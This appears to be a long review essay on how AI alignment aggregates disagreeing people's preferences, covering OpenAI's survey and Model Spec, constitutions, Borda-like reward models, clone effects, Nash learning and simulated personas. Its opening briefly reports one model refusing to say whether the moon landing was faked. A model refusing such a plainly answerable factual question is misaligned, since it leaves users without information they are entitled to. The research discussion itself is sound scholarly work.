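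The same model was more willing than the model with Anthropic's constitution to answer controversial questions when the evidence was clear. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues find this consistent with the model's tendency to stay out of politics, because a model that values objectivity should also state facts plainly. But X thinks the town's episode is like the moon landing, while Y thinks it is like politics.

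### OpenAI worked backwards from answers

OpenAI's consultation worked in the opposite direction, with participants judging particular answers and the company then inferring what principles they might want. In February 2025, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with about a thousand people, and in August it published its collective alignment survey, with participants in 19 countries. A third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people's values might differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI had used a model to write three of the four answers, to represent different opinions about how best to respond.

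The company wanted to know where these people disagreed with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. It asked a reasoning model to rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that participants agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

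An average like this can hide divisions among the public. If the Spec's ranking matched X's views 95 percent of the time and Y's only 57.5 percent, the town's average would also be 80 percent. Polis's score would differ between the two cases, because Polis multiplies the groups' figures instead of averaging over people. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreement among its participants matters and leaves it for later research.

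OpenAI tried two methods of turning the gaps into proposals. The first was automated, with a reasoning model suggesting changes and testing whether they improved agreement. The second was slower and relied on a researcher reading people's explanations. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

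Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. One adopted change reworded the guidance on political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), which reproduces part of OpenAI's list. LLMBase, a site that summarises AI news, reports that the reviewers did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica.

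OpenAI's account suggests that someone who judges a single political message can't see what would happen if a campaign sent out millions, each aimed at a different voter. Participants also rated erotic content without being asked to consider children's safety or emotional dependence. These are good reasons to treat case-by-case judgments with care, and they apply equally to a district that counts votes on individual answers. But OpenAI never presented these considerations to the participants to see if they would change their minds, and it didn't check its final proposals with them. Better survey methods can't settle whether a company should have the last word, because that is a question about legitimacy.

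It is unclear whether the October 2026 revision drew on this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance, but doesn't mention the earlier survey. Much of what the survey contributed may have survived anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in both philosophy and practice.

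### Who decides what a principle means?

Suppose the town adopted the constitution that the thousand Americans wrote. One of its principles favours "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", which supports C. Another favours clear and concise answers, which supports A. A third favours the response most grounded in facts. X would take that to be A, because X thinks the dissenters have their facts wrong, and Y would take it to be C.

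Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model and that choosing between conflicting principles "will need much more human input and care". Halpern and colleagues similarly argue that writing any constitution is already an act of aggregation, and that somebody must then use discretion to resolve the conflicts within it.

A small calculation shows how training would resolve them here. Suppose the training process draws one of the three principles at random each time the model compares A with C. If the model picks C under "grounded in facts", C wins two thirds of the comparisons, and the standard reward model scores C about 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than A. If the model picks A under that principle, A gets the same lead. If the model picked C under that principle but the researchers had merged it with "all sides", A and C would tie.

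So the result depends on how the model reads each principle and how many principles end up on each side, and the parents didn't vote on either. This is implicit aggregation again, at a later step, and it also brings back the problem of clones. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates so that popular ideas wouldn't get extra weight by accident, but merging also requires judgment. They reduced ten statements about objectivity to four, and it would be hard to show that four was a better number than two or six.

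Selecting for agreement makes the difficulty worse. In the town's vote, the two statements that would have settled what the assistant should do both failed, and the one that passed was open to different interpretations by X and Y. Huang and colleagues are encouraged by the low level of disagreement in their data. For the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points. Some of that agreement surely reflects real common ground, but few people, whatever their views, will vote against an assistant that is kind, honest and helpful. The researchers also warn that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it.

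General principles have some use. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutions, cites earlier research in which a few broad principles about the good of humanity were enough to make a model fairly harmless. The same research found that specific principles were better for controlling the finer details of behaviour, and the difference between A and C is one of those details to everybody outside the town.

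OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues convincingly against relying on a model's intelligence to interpret the principles correctly. Intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there is a right answer to find, but it doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing definite to debate, and the model would make all the decisions. A more intelligent tutor might describe the dispute between X and Y more accurately, but it would still need a reason to side with one of them.

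### Adding cases to the principles

The natural remedy is to ask people about examples as well. Judges give meaning to a constitution by deciding cases, and OpenAI uses this analogy for its own document. The document pairs many of its principles with short sample prompts, each followed by a response that complies and one that doesn't. A district could show A, B and C to parents alongside the word "fairly" and ask which one they had in mind. Sixty would still say A, but the district would learn before training the model that the parents didn't agree.

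Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, took this further with data from OpenAI's survey. For each prompt, participants had rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add criteria of their own. After cleaning, the collection contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The researchers scored each answer by adding up the weighted average ratings of the criteria it met. Each criterion's weight was the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so sixteen raters gave a criterion twice the weight that one rater did.

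Unlike a vote on principles, these ratings record how strongly people feel. Suppose the criterion is "mentions the main dissent", and X's members each rate it −2. If Y's members each rate it 9, the average is 2.4 and the assistant should mention the dissent. If Y's members rate it 2 instead, the average is −0.4 and it shouldn't. Like the utilitarian sum, the method responds to strength of feeling and needs everyone's ratings to be on one scale.

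Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individual raters preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, which they matched on about three quarters of the pairs. This makes them useful to a designer who wants to know what a group prefers on average, but less reassuring to someone whose preferences differ from the average.

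The criteria also conflict with each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. The researchers also made a condensed version of the data, with up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt, and it omits both of these. They say this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. A model that followed it would get clear guidance where participants agreed, but no guidance on whether to include religious context the user hadn't asked for.

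The choice of examples matters for the same reason. OpenAI says examples should expose difficult conflicts and take a clear position on them. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the October 2026 revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. A district would be tempted to choose obvious examples too, because parents can approve them without a quarrel, even though it needs those examples least.

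### Putting the principles in order

Another remedy is to say in advance which principle prevails. OpenAI's Spec does this with a chain of command, which gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. A few rules about serious harm are fixed, but developers can change most of the defaults, and users can change them further within limits the developers set. The safety rule therefore overrides a user's request for help with a bomb, while a user who asks the model to make fun of them can override the default against abuse.

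For the tutor, this would settle a conflict between the district and a pupil, because the district's instructions rank higher, but not the conflict between X and Y, whose members all have equal authority.

A ranking of the values themselves would come closer. The Spec has some rulings of this sort. For instance, when honesty conflicts with warmth, the model should be polite but should not tell white lies. The October 2026 version calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that the section on faithfulness now contains the chain of command. Mowshowitz observes that few people would object to any of the five values and that the values often conflict.

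The town could vote on its own ranking of the principles. If "reflect all sides" ranked above "be concise", the tutor would give C, and parents would know why. But a strict ranking can lead to absurd results, since the tutor would have to include a theory that three people hold even if that doubled the length of every answer. X would also anticipate the outcome and vote to put accuracy first. People would then argue about the ranking instead of about A and C, though perhaps more calmly, because nobody can foresee every question the ranking will decide.

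Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) avoid a fixed order of values by collecting judgments for one context at a time. People describe the values they want to guide the model in a particular situation, and then judge which of two values is wiser there. The result is a moral graph, in which the values are points and each judgment is an arrow towards the wiser value. The ranking of two values can therefore change from one situation to another.

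In the town, some parents might value giving children one clear account, and others might value remembering the dead by name. When a pupil is revising for an exam, most people might judge the clear account wiser. When the pupil's own great-grandfather died in the episode, many members of X might judge it wiser to remember him, although they would never vote for C over A. A tutor that followed that judgment could arrive at D, the majority's account with the names of the dead. Asking people which value is wiser in a particular situation is the most promising answer to the problem of ranking principles, because opponents might honestly agree on it.

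This approach still needs a rule for cases where people disagree. If sixty people draw an arrow one way and forty draw it the other, someone has to decide what to do with the forty. Arrows that follow majorities can also form a cycle, just as the votes on P, Q and R did. The model also has to recognise which situation it is in. A pupil revising for an exam, for example, may not mention that a great-grandfather was part of the story.

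### Going back to the public

The district could also treat the first constitution as a draft. It would train the assistant, publish its answers to fifty typical questions together with the principles it relied on, and ask parents where it had misread them. OpenAI says the only way to know whether a proposed rule matches what people meant is to ask them about the rule and its effects on the model's behaviour. Asking people again is feasible, at least for a survey. Hitzig and colleagues had 685 of the original participants return to rate new answers, and recruited 297 new people as a check.

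A second consultation would catch misunderstandings. The parents could say if they had meant "fairly" to include the names of the dead and the assistant had left them out, and the district could add a sentence to the constitution. A second consultation would help less with real disagreement, because X and Y would object to different answers and the district would again need a rule for weighing their objections.

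The district would also have to repeat the exercise whenever it changed models, even if nobody in the town had changed their mind. OpenAI found that different reasoning models applied the Spec differently, and *C3AI* noted in 2025 that nobody had yet measured how closely a trained model follows a particular principle in its constitution. OpenAI has since published a set of scenarios to test this. Its newer models comply better than its older ones, though it said in October 2026 that they still don't fully reflect the Spec. The parents could test their tutor in a similar way by writing down which answers they would accept as fair for each of the fifty questions. They would then have voted on fifty answers as well as on the principles, and the district would probably learn more from the votes on the answers.

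## Is averaging already a voting rule, and what does it get wrong?

Suppose the district skipped the juries and the constitution and trained a reward model on all the parents' comparisons pooled together. Under idealised conditions, the fitted scores would rank the answers exactly as the Borda count would. The district would then be using a voting rule that nobody in the town had chosen, though pooling the comparisons looks more like averaging than voting. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that this happens even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

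### Why pooled comparisons produce a Borda ranking

Let $p(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$, and let $r(y)$ be the reward model's score for $y$. The standard model predicts the share from the gap in scores, using the curve $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Assume that the comparisons cover every pair equally often, that there are enough of them to pin down the shares, and that each answer can have any score at all. Training then looks for the scores that minimise

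$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} p(y,z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

To find the minimum, raise the score of one answer $y$ a little and hold the others fixed. For each rival $z$, the loss changes at the rate $\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - p(y,z)$, which is the predicted share minus the real one. At the best scores these differences must cancel out over all the rivals, because otherwise a small move up or down would improve the fit. Therefore

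$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} p(y,z)$$

The right-hand side is $y$'s Borda count divided by the number of voters. So the best-fitting model matches each answer's total number of wins, even if it mispredicts individual contests.

We still need to show that more wins mean a higher score. Adding one half to both sides, as if each answer also tied with itself, makes the left-hand side $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\sum_z \sigma(t-r(z))$. This function is the same for every answer and always increases with $t$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

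The town's Borda counts were 140 for C, 120 for A and 40 for B. If A's score is 0, the equations put C at about 0.31 and B at about −1.24. The fitted model then makes these predictions:

| Contest | Real share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 60% | 42% |
| A over B | 60% | 78% |
| C over B | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts every row incorrectly but gets each answer's total right. For example, A gets 60 + 60 = 120 actual votes, and the model predicts 42 + 78 = 120. It can match these totals only by predicting the wrong winner between A and C.

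The result is much older than language models. Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929, in a paper on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and so did Lester Ford in 1957, but they all assumed that a single set of scores had generated the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues, whose survey contains the short proof above, credit Anderson and three co-authors with the closest earlier version, from 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, then applied the result to RLHF with annotators who disagree. They treat an annotator's identity as "hidden context", which affects the judgments but is not an input to the reward model.

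The next stage of training can turn a small lead into near certainty. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the model's chance of giving answer $y$ before this stage, then ideally its chance afterwards is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{s\,r(y)}$, where $s$ is the strength of the training. If the tutor was equally likely to give A and C before this stage, then with $s = 10$, C's lead of 0.31 makes it about 21 times as likely as A.

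Preparing the data differently would change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers take a majority vote on each comparison before fitting the scores, and discard the minority's judgments as noise. This produces Copeland's method, which ranks answers by their number of head-to-head wins. A wins two contests, C wins one and B wins none, so the tutor would learn to give A. The choice between A and C can therefore depend on what looks like a data-cleaning step.

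### A near-copy can change the winner

Like the Borda count, the pooled model picks A when parents compare only A and C, but switches to C when the list also includes B, a clone of C. The model counts C's wins over B towards C's score, and C beats B by 100 to 0 while A beats B by only 60 to 40.

The result also depends on how often B comes up. Suppose a language model writes the candidate answers and B makes up a share $b$ of them. Against B, C does 40 percentage points better than A. Against either of the other two, C does 10 points worse, counting an answer's contest with itself as a tie. So C comes out ahead when

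$$0.4\,b > 0.1\,(1-b)$$

that is, when $b$ is above one fifth. The tutor's view of local history would then depend on whether some other model tends to write vaguely, and no parent would have to change their mind.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard method lacks robustness to approximate clones, the property that adding an answer very close to an existing one barely changes any of the scores. Their remedy gives more weight to unusual answers. They represent answers as points in a space and give each answer $y$ a weight $w(y)$, the share of the space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other candidate. They then multiply the loss term for each pair of answers $y$ and $z$ by $w(y)\,w(z)$. Adding a near-copy mostly splits the original's weight between the two and leaves the other weights about the same. If the answers are already evenly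 spread, the weighted method gives the same scores as the standard one.

Procaccia and colleagues tried this on the prompt "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, the standard method gave descriptions of romance the highest average score. After they added near-copies, descriptions of art had the highest average. The weighted method's scores hardly changed. They built this example to show the problem, and they say it doesn't indicate how common the problem is in practice.

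The remedy leaves the designer to decide how to turn answers into points, how to measure distance, and what counts as the whole space. These choices could determine which answer wins in the town's dispute. If the answers lie on a line from 0 to 1, with A at 0, C at 0.9 and B at 1, B's weight is only 0.05 and A wins. If B and C swap places, B's weight is 0.5 and C wins. The second arrangement seems at least as natural, since B is a vaguer version of C and might well sit slightly closer to A.

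Procaccia and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover the town, because they assume that people choose almost at random between two almost identical answers. All hundred people in the town choose C over B every time. If they had chosen between B and C at random, B could never have pushed A out of first place. B is therefore more a decoy than a duplicate, and removing duplicates from the data wouldn't reliably catch it.

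### Overruling everybody at once

The Borda count never ranks an answer below one that everybody likes less, so a reward model with unrestricted scores won't either. But a real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, which means calculating scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that the standard method, along with a wide family of similar ones, can then give the higher score to an answer that every single annotator likes less. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the published proof, but the result holds once it is corrected.)

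For example, suppose the reward model counts only words about the majority's account and words of general background. Sixty people like both kinds equally. The other forty dislike words about the majority's account and don't care about background.

| Answer | Words on majority's account | Words of background | Order for the 60 | Order for the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 200 | 100 | 1st | 4th |
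| Revised | 99 | 102 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Medium | 100 | 100 | 3rd | 3rd |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 4th | 1st |

Everybody prefers the revised answer to the medium one, but the model ranks it lower. With all six pairs equally represented, the best-fitting weights are about 0.0028 for each word on the majority's account and 0.0005 for each word of background. The revised answer has one fewer word on the majority's account, which lowers its score by 0.0028, and two more words of background, which raise it by only 0.0010.

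The town splits 60 to 40 on the other five pairs, and the answers in those pairs differ by a hundred words or more. These five pairs therefore almost determine the weights, and ordering the sixth pair correctly would improve the fit very little. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. If everybody agreed about everything, larger weights would always fit better. When people disagree, weights that are too large worsen the fit, so the comparisons' total influence is limited, and most of it goes to those that are common or involve big differences.

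In Ge and colleagues' construction, as in this one, the two answers ranked in the wrong order are nearly identical, so the mistake would do little harm. The greater worry is that a guarantee proved for unrestricted scores can fail for the kind of model people train. Unanimity is also more common than it sounds if the voters are principles rather than people. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that one answer could be more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another and still get a lower score.

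A more flexible model can still fail. Hollender and Kraiczy found failures for polynomial scores of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width of two or more. But they constructed a new set of answers to make each size of model fail, so this doesn't mean that a large reward model will fail on a given dataset. They also showed that better data can help. If the differences between the compared answers are equally large and point evenly in all directions, a weighted-sum model respects unanimous preferences under suitable assumptions, although it can still contradict a consistent majority.

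Ge and colleagues instead changed the rule. Their method fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that a weighted sum could put there without violating a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. Nasipuri and colleagues allow each answer a small correction to its score and penalise the weighted sum for each unanimous or majority preference it violates. On real data from a deliberation experiment, the resulting weighted sum violated 16 percent fewer of these preferences than the standard one.

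### When the majority goes in circles

A list of scores also can't represent majority preferences that form a cycle. In the earlier example with 23 voters, majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, so any ranking of the three contradicts at least one of those majorities. The pooled model picks R, which has the highest Borda count.

A maximal lottery avoids this by choosing probabilities instead of a winner. Let $M(y,z)$ be the number of voters who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the number who prefer $z$ to $y$. The lottery $p^*$ is the one that does at least as well as any other lottery $q$ on average:

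$$\sum_{y,z} p^*(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

Here the margins are 1 for P over Q, 3 for Q over R, and 7 for R over P. In a three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so P gets 3/11, Q gets 7/11 and R gets 1/11. Against P, the lottery picks Q with probability 7/11 and loses by 1, picks R with probability 1/11 and wins by 7, and otherwise picks P and ties, so its expected margin is zero. The same is true against Q and R. Q is the most likely choice because its only defeat is by a single vote, and R, the pooled model's favourite, is the least likely.

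Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that Munos and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to a language model. It does not use scores. The developer trains one model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then trains the assistant to win such comparisons against rival versions of itself. The goal is a policy $\pi$, meaning a probability for each possible answer to each prompt, that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

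$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

$P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that people prefer an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. When there is one prompt, a short list of answers and no penalty for changing the model's behaviour, the solution is the maximal lottery.

This wouldn't help the minority in the town. A beats both other answers head-to-head, so the maximal lottery always gives A, with or without B and however much Y hates it. Nash learning reflects an inconsistent majority more faithfully than the pooled model does, but it still follows the majority completely when the majority is consistent. Its resistance to clones is also limited. Adding an exact copy of an answer makes no difference, but Halpern and colleagues note that even an extremely close approximation can shift the probabilities.

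### How much satisfaction can be lost

None of these methods measures how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users would each lose one point from seeing it and 20 percent would each gain ten. Showing it would raise average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but the chatbot learns to leave it out because four out of five comparisons favor answers without it.

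How consistently people choose reveals a little about how strongly they feel, because someone with a weak preference will sometimes pick the other answer. But strong preferences are hard to tell apart, because someone who already picks the same answer 99 times in 100 would choose almost the same way if they cared twice as much. This is why two populations can produce identical comparisons but differ in total satisfaction.

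Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much a method can lose in this way. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and suppose that a person with utilities $u$ prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(z)))$. A higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. The distortion of a method $f$ is

$$\text{dist}(f) = \sup_{D}\; \frac{\max_y U_D(y)}{U_D(f)}$$

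where $D$ is a population, $U_D(y)$ is its average utility from answer $y$, and $U_D(f)$ is its average utility from whatever $f$ chooses after unlimited comparisons. The symbol sup means that $D$ is the least favourable population. A distortion of 2 guarantees people at least half of the best possible average.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and 32 percent of people assign a utility of 1 to one special answer and 0 to every other answer. The remaining 68 percent assign 0 to the special answer and 0.1 to every other. The minority nearly always picks the special answer, while the majority picks against it only 73 percent of the time, so the special answer wins half its contests, as does every other answer. If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can identify the special answer, and with a long list a guess will almost certainly be wrong. Yet the special answer's average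 utility is 0.32, more than four times the 0.07 of any other answer.

The table gives the worst cases for large $\beta$ and $m$ possible answers. It combines Gölz and colleagues' results with those of *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026), which showed that the Borda count's distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$. The earlier upper limit grew in proportion to $\beta^2$.

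| Method | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Any rule, with one comparison per person | At least about $\beta/2$ |
| Maximal lotteries | About $\beta/2$ |
| Borda count | About $\beta$ |
| Copeland | About $\beta$ |
| Plurality | At least about half of $e^\beta$ or half of $m$, whichever is smaller |
| Random dictatorship | At least about $m$ |

By this standard the Borda count is a decent rule, at worst about twice as bad as the best possible. But RLHF usually adds a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, and Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. In their example, one answer appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the original model hardly ever gives it. The reward model fits the comparisons involving that answer well but ranks two other answers in the wrong order. Because the penalty keeps the assistant from switching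 to the first answer, it ends up giving the worse of the other two. Nash learning's distortion stays at about $\beta/2$ even with the penalty.

This example depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. These are also worst cases, and the town's losses are much smaller. If Y's dislike of A is mild, the pooled model's choice of C gives 760 of a possible 920 points, a ratio of 1.2. If the dislike is strong, C is the best answer, and Nash learning's choice gives 600 of a possible 760 points.

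### Experiments with pooled feedback

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters. One group liked short answers, one liked detailed answers, and one liked technical answers. A single reward model trained on all their comparisons predicted the choices of new raters 46.9 percent of the time. Training a separate model for each of three clusters of similar raters raised accuracy to 67.9 percent and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

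The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is somewhat doubtful. The pooled model scored below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, which a sensible compromise between three groups shouldn't do. The dataset had only 971 comparisons on 20 prompts, and the reward models were simple regressions. Gopinadh and colleagues also blame a dominant majority group, although their three groups were equal in size. Separate models postpone the problem, since a shared tutor still needs a way to choose between them.

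Siththaranjan and colleagues' older experiment used real people's comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
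|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling kept most of the helpfulness but lost much of the safety. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where the judgments conflicted. When they judged answers by the bottom of the range, the model scored the harmful answer higher only 13.4 percent of the time, and it was 66.2 percent accurate on helpfulness. A developer can therefore detect a conflict in pooled data without knowing who gave which judgment. For the tutor, the district could tell from a low score at the bottom of A's range that some parents strongly object to it.

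These experiments, like the one on Paris, measured reward models. None of them trained a chatbot and checked its answers, so the size of the effect on a finished assistant is still mostly theoretical.

### The case for keeping Borda

The Borda count may suit a shared assistant. Halpern and colleagues explain that it rewards answers that do reasonably well against many alternatives, so it tends to choose a compromise over an answer that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. In the town example, it chooses C. Critics usually complain that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones, but a school district might accept some blandness from a tutor that every family has to share.

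Siththaranjan and colleagues' analysis supports this up to a point. They show that an answer's Borda score is the average, over people, of the share of answers that each person likes less. Stronger feelings therefore give nobody extra weight. That hurts the low-income students in their example, but it stops a small group with extreme views from deciding for everyone else. If people's disagreements are about equally large and similarly distributed for every answer, the Borda count does rank answers by average utility. That could be roughly true of disagreements about tone or length, but it is unlikely in the town, where people differ much more about A than about C.

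The weak point of this defence is that the result depends on which answers are listed. In the town, the pooled model picks the compromise only because B comes up often enough. A developer who wants the advantages of Borda should choose the candidates deliberately and publish them. It would also help to refit the scores without the near-copies and see if the winner changes. If it does, the comparisons haven't settled which answer should win.

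### Does a blended persona follow Borda too?

These theorems cover reward models that developers fit to recorded comparisons, so they don't count against blended personas, even if those also average people's values. Nobody has proved that a model prompted to act as a blend of X and Y follows the Borda count or any other fixed rule. The model has no table of comparisons to fit when it answers. RLHF may have shaped its general habits, but the annotators whose preferences were used weren't the town's parents. Averaged steering vectors do follow a known formula, but that formula adds up directions inside the model, where opposed views can cancel, rather than counting anyone's preferences between answers.

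The lack of a theorem about personas doesn't count in their favour either. Lee and colleagues found that the wording of a prompt changed how often one role dominated the answer, which suggests that personas may not follow a stable rule. The district could test its own persona by asking it many times to choose between A and C, then adding B as an option. It could also rewrite Y's statements to make the dislike of A milder. The Borda count would respond to the addition of B but not to the milder dislike, while an impartial observer would do the opposite. If the persona's choices changed when the district only reworded the instructions, the parents would have no rule to approve or reject.

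## Do simulated personas represent the people they stand for?

A blended persona and a simulated vote both depend on the model being right about what the parents think. Researchers have tested simulated people in many ways, and their results look contradictory until one separates four things that a simulation can get right or wrong independently:

- the population's average answer
- the spread of answers around that average, including which opinions go together
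- the answers of one particular person
- that person's choice on a new kind of question

Suppose a model simulates all hundred parents, and Y strongly dislikes A. If every simulated parent gives each answer the town's average rating (6 for A, 6.6 for B and 7.6 for C), the simulated averages match the real ones exactly, which is all an impartial observer would need. But the simulated parents would all vote for C, while sixty of the real ones prefer A.

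Matching the spread of views in a group can also conflict with predicting each person's view correctly. Suppose nothing the model knows about a family reveals its view. If the model gives every parent X's ranking, it is right about 60 of them, but no ballot reflects the minority's view. If it gives X's ranking to a random 60 and Y's to the rest, it is right about only 52 on average. But the random version has the correct number of each ballot, so the Borda count elects C, as it would with the real parents. The first version elects A, even though it predicts more parents correctly. Jarrett and colleagues judge representation by the group's outcome, so by their standard the random version represents the parents better.

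### Personas built from labels

The simplest way to simulate a person is to give the model a few facts about them, such as age, race, education and party, and ask how they would answer. Early studies mostly looked at averages. Santurkar and colleagues (2023), as described in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), found that models trained on human feedback leaned left of US demographic groups and poorly reflected the views of people over 65.

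More recent studies find bigger problems with the spread of simulated opinions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models the demographic profiles of people who had answered three US surveys. The simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did for real people, and opinions within each party varied too little. GPT-6.1 Sol, the one frontier model, was the most extreme on every measure, though it had to answer all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

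*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports even larger exaggerations. In the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, people's political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but in the models' answers they explained 60 to 69 percent. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation among real people and explained as much as 67 percent in the models' answers.

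*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) seems to find the opposite: groups that differ substantially in real life often received very similar simulated answers. Both findings can be true, because a model can exaggerate the familiar opinions associated with a label like "conservative" but may hardly change its answer for a less familiar combination of attributes. The 2026 study defined groups by up to four attributes and tested moral judgments and visual preferences as well as politics.

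The district should therefore be wary of simulating "a parent from Y" from the label alone. It could get a caricature of Y's dissent if the model's training data covered the dispute, or something close to the model's default parent if it didn't. Pew Research Center, which has run its own experiments, adds that AI estimates tend to understate public disagreement and represent Republican views less accurately than Democratic ones.

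### Adding variety without adding noise

Bang and colleagues tried to make the simulated people less predictable by raising the randomness of the model's output, telling it that real people hold mixed views, and adding backstories. These changes weakened the excessive correlations, but mostly by making each simulated person less consistent. When asked the same question twice, one model's simulated people moved to the other side of the scale in 15 to 18 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for real people asked again after ten days.

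Bang and colleagues' own method instead gives each simulated person a lasting level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and particular issues on which they disagree with their party. People who follow politics less disagree with their party on more issues. The method then makes each person's answers more consistent and adjusts the totals to match published results for each party. With the same model, simulated people changed sides in 7.4 percent of cases, and opinions on unrelated issues were only about 10 percent more correlated than among real people. When the researchers compared methods at an equal level of consistency, theirs reproduced the correlations best in all six combinations of survey and open model.

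*CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach. A language model supplies one reference decision, and a smaller model adds a personal deviation for each simulated participant. But Bang and colleagues draw their differences at random, so if a parent in their simulated town objects to A, we can't tell from that which real parent does.

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned each respondent's answers to World Values Survey questions on subjects such as religion, authority and family into a short description. A model then answered other survey questions from each description, and the researchers averaged the results by country. In most cases across twelve models and ten countries, these value-based personas predicted average answers better than personas based on nationality or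 demographics. The gains were largest for countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana.

The answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues added a correction. If $p_k$ is the predicted chance of an answer with the value $r_k$ on the survey's scale, the corrected chance is

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

Setting $T$ above 1 spreads the probability over more answers, which by itself usually pulls the average towards the middle of the scale, so the researchers choose $\beta$ to restore the original average. They estimated $T$ from other questions, and the corrected distributions came much closer to the human ones. The correction helps a developer estimate how many parents will object to an answer, but not which ones. If the developer widens each persona's answers separately, the added variety is the kind of noise that Bang and colleagues warn about.

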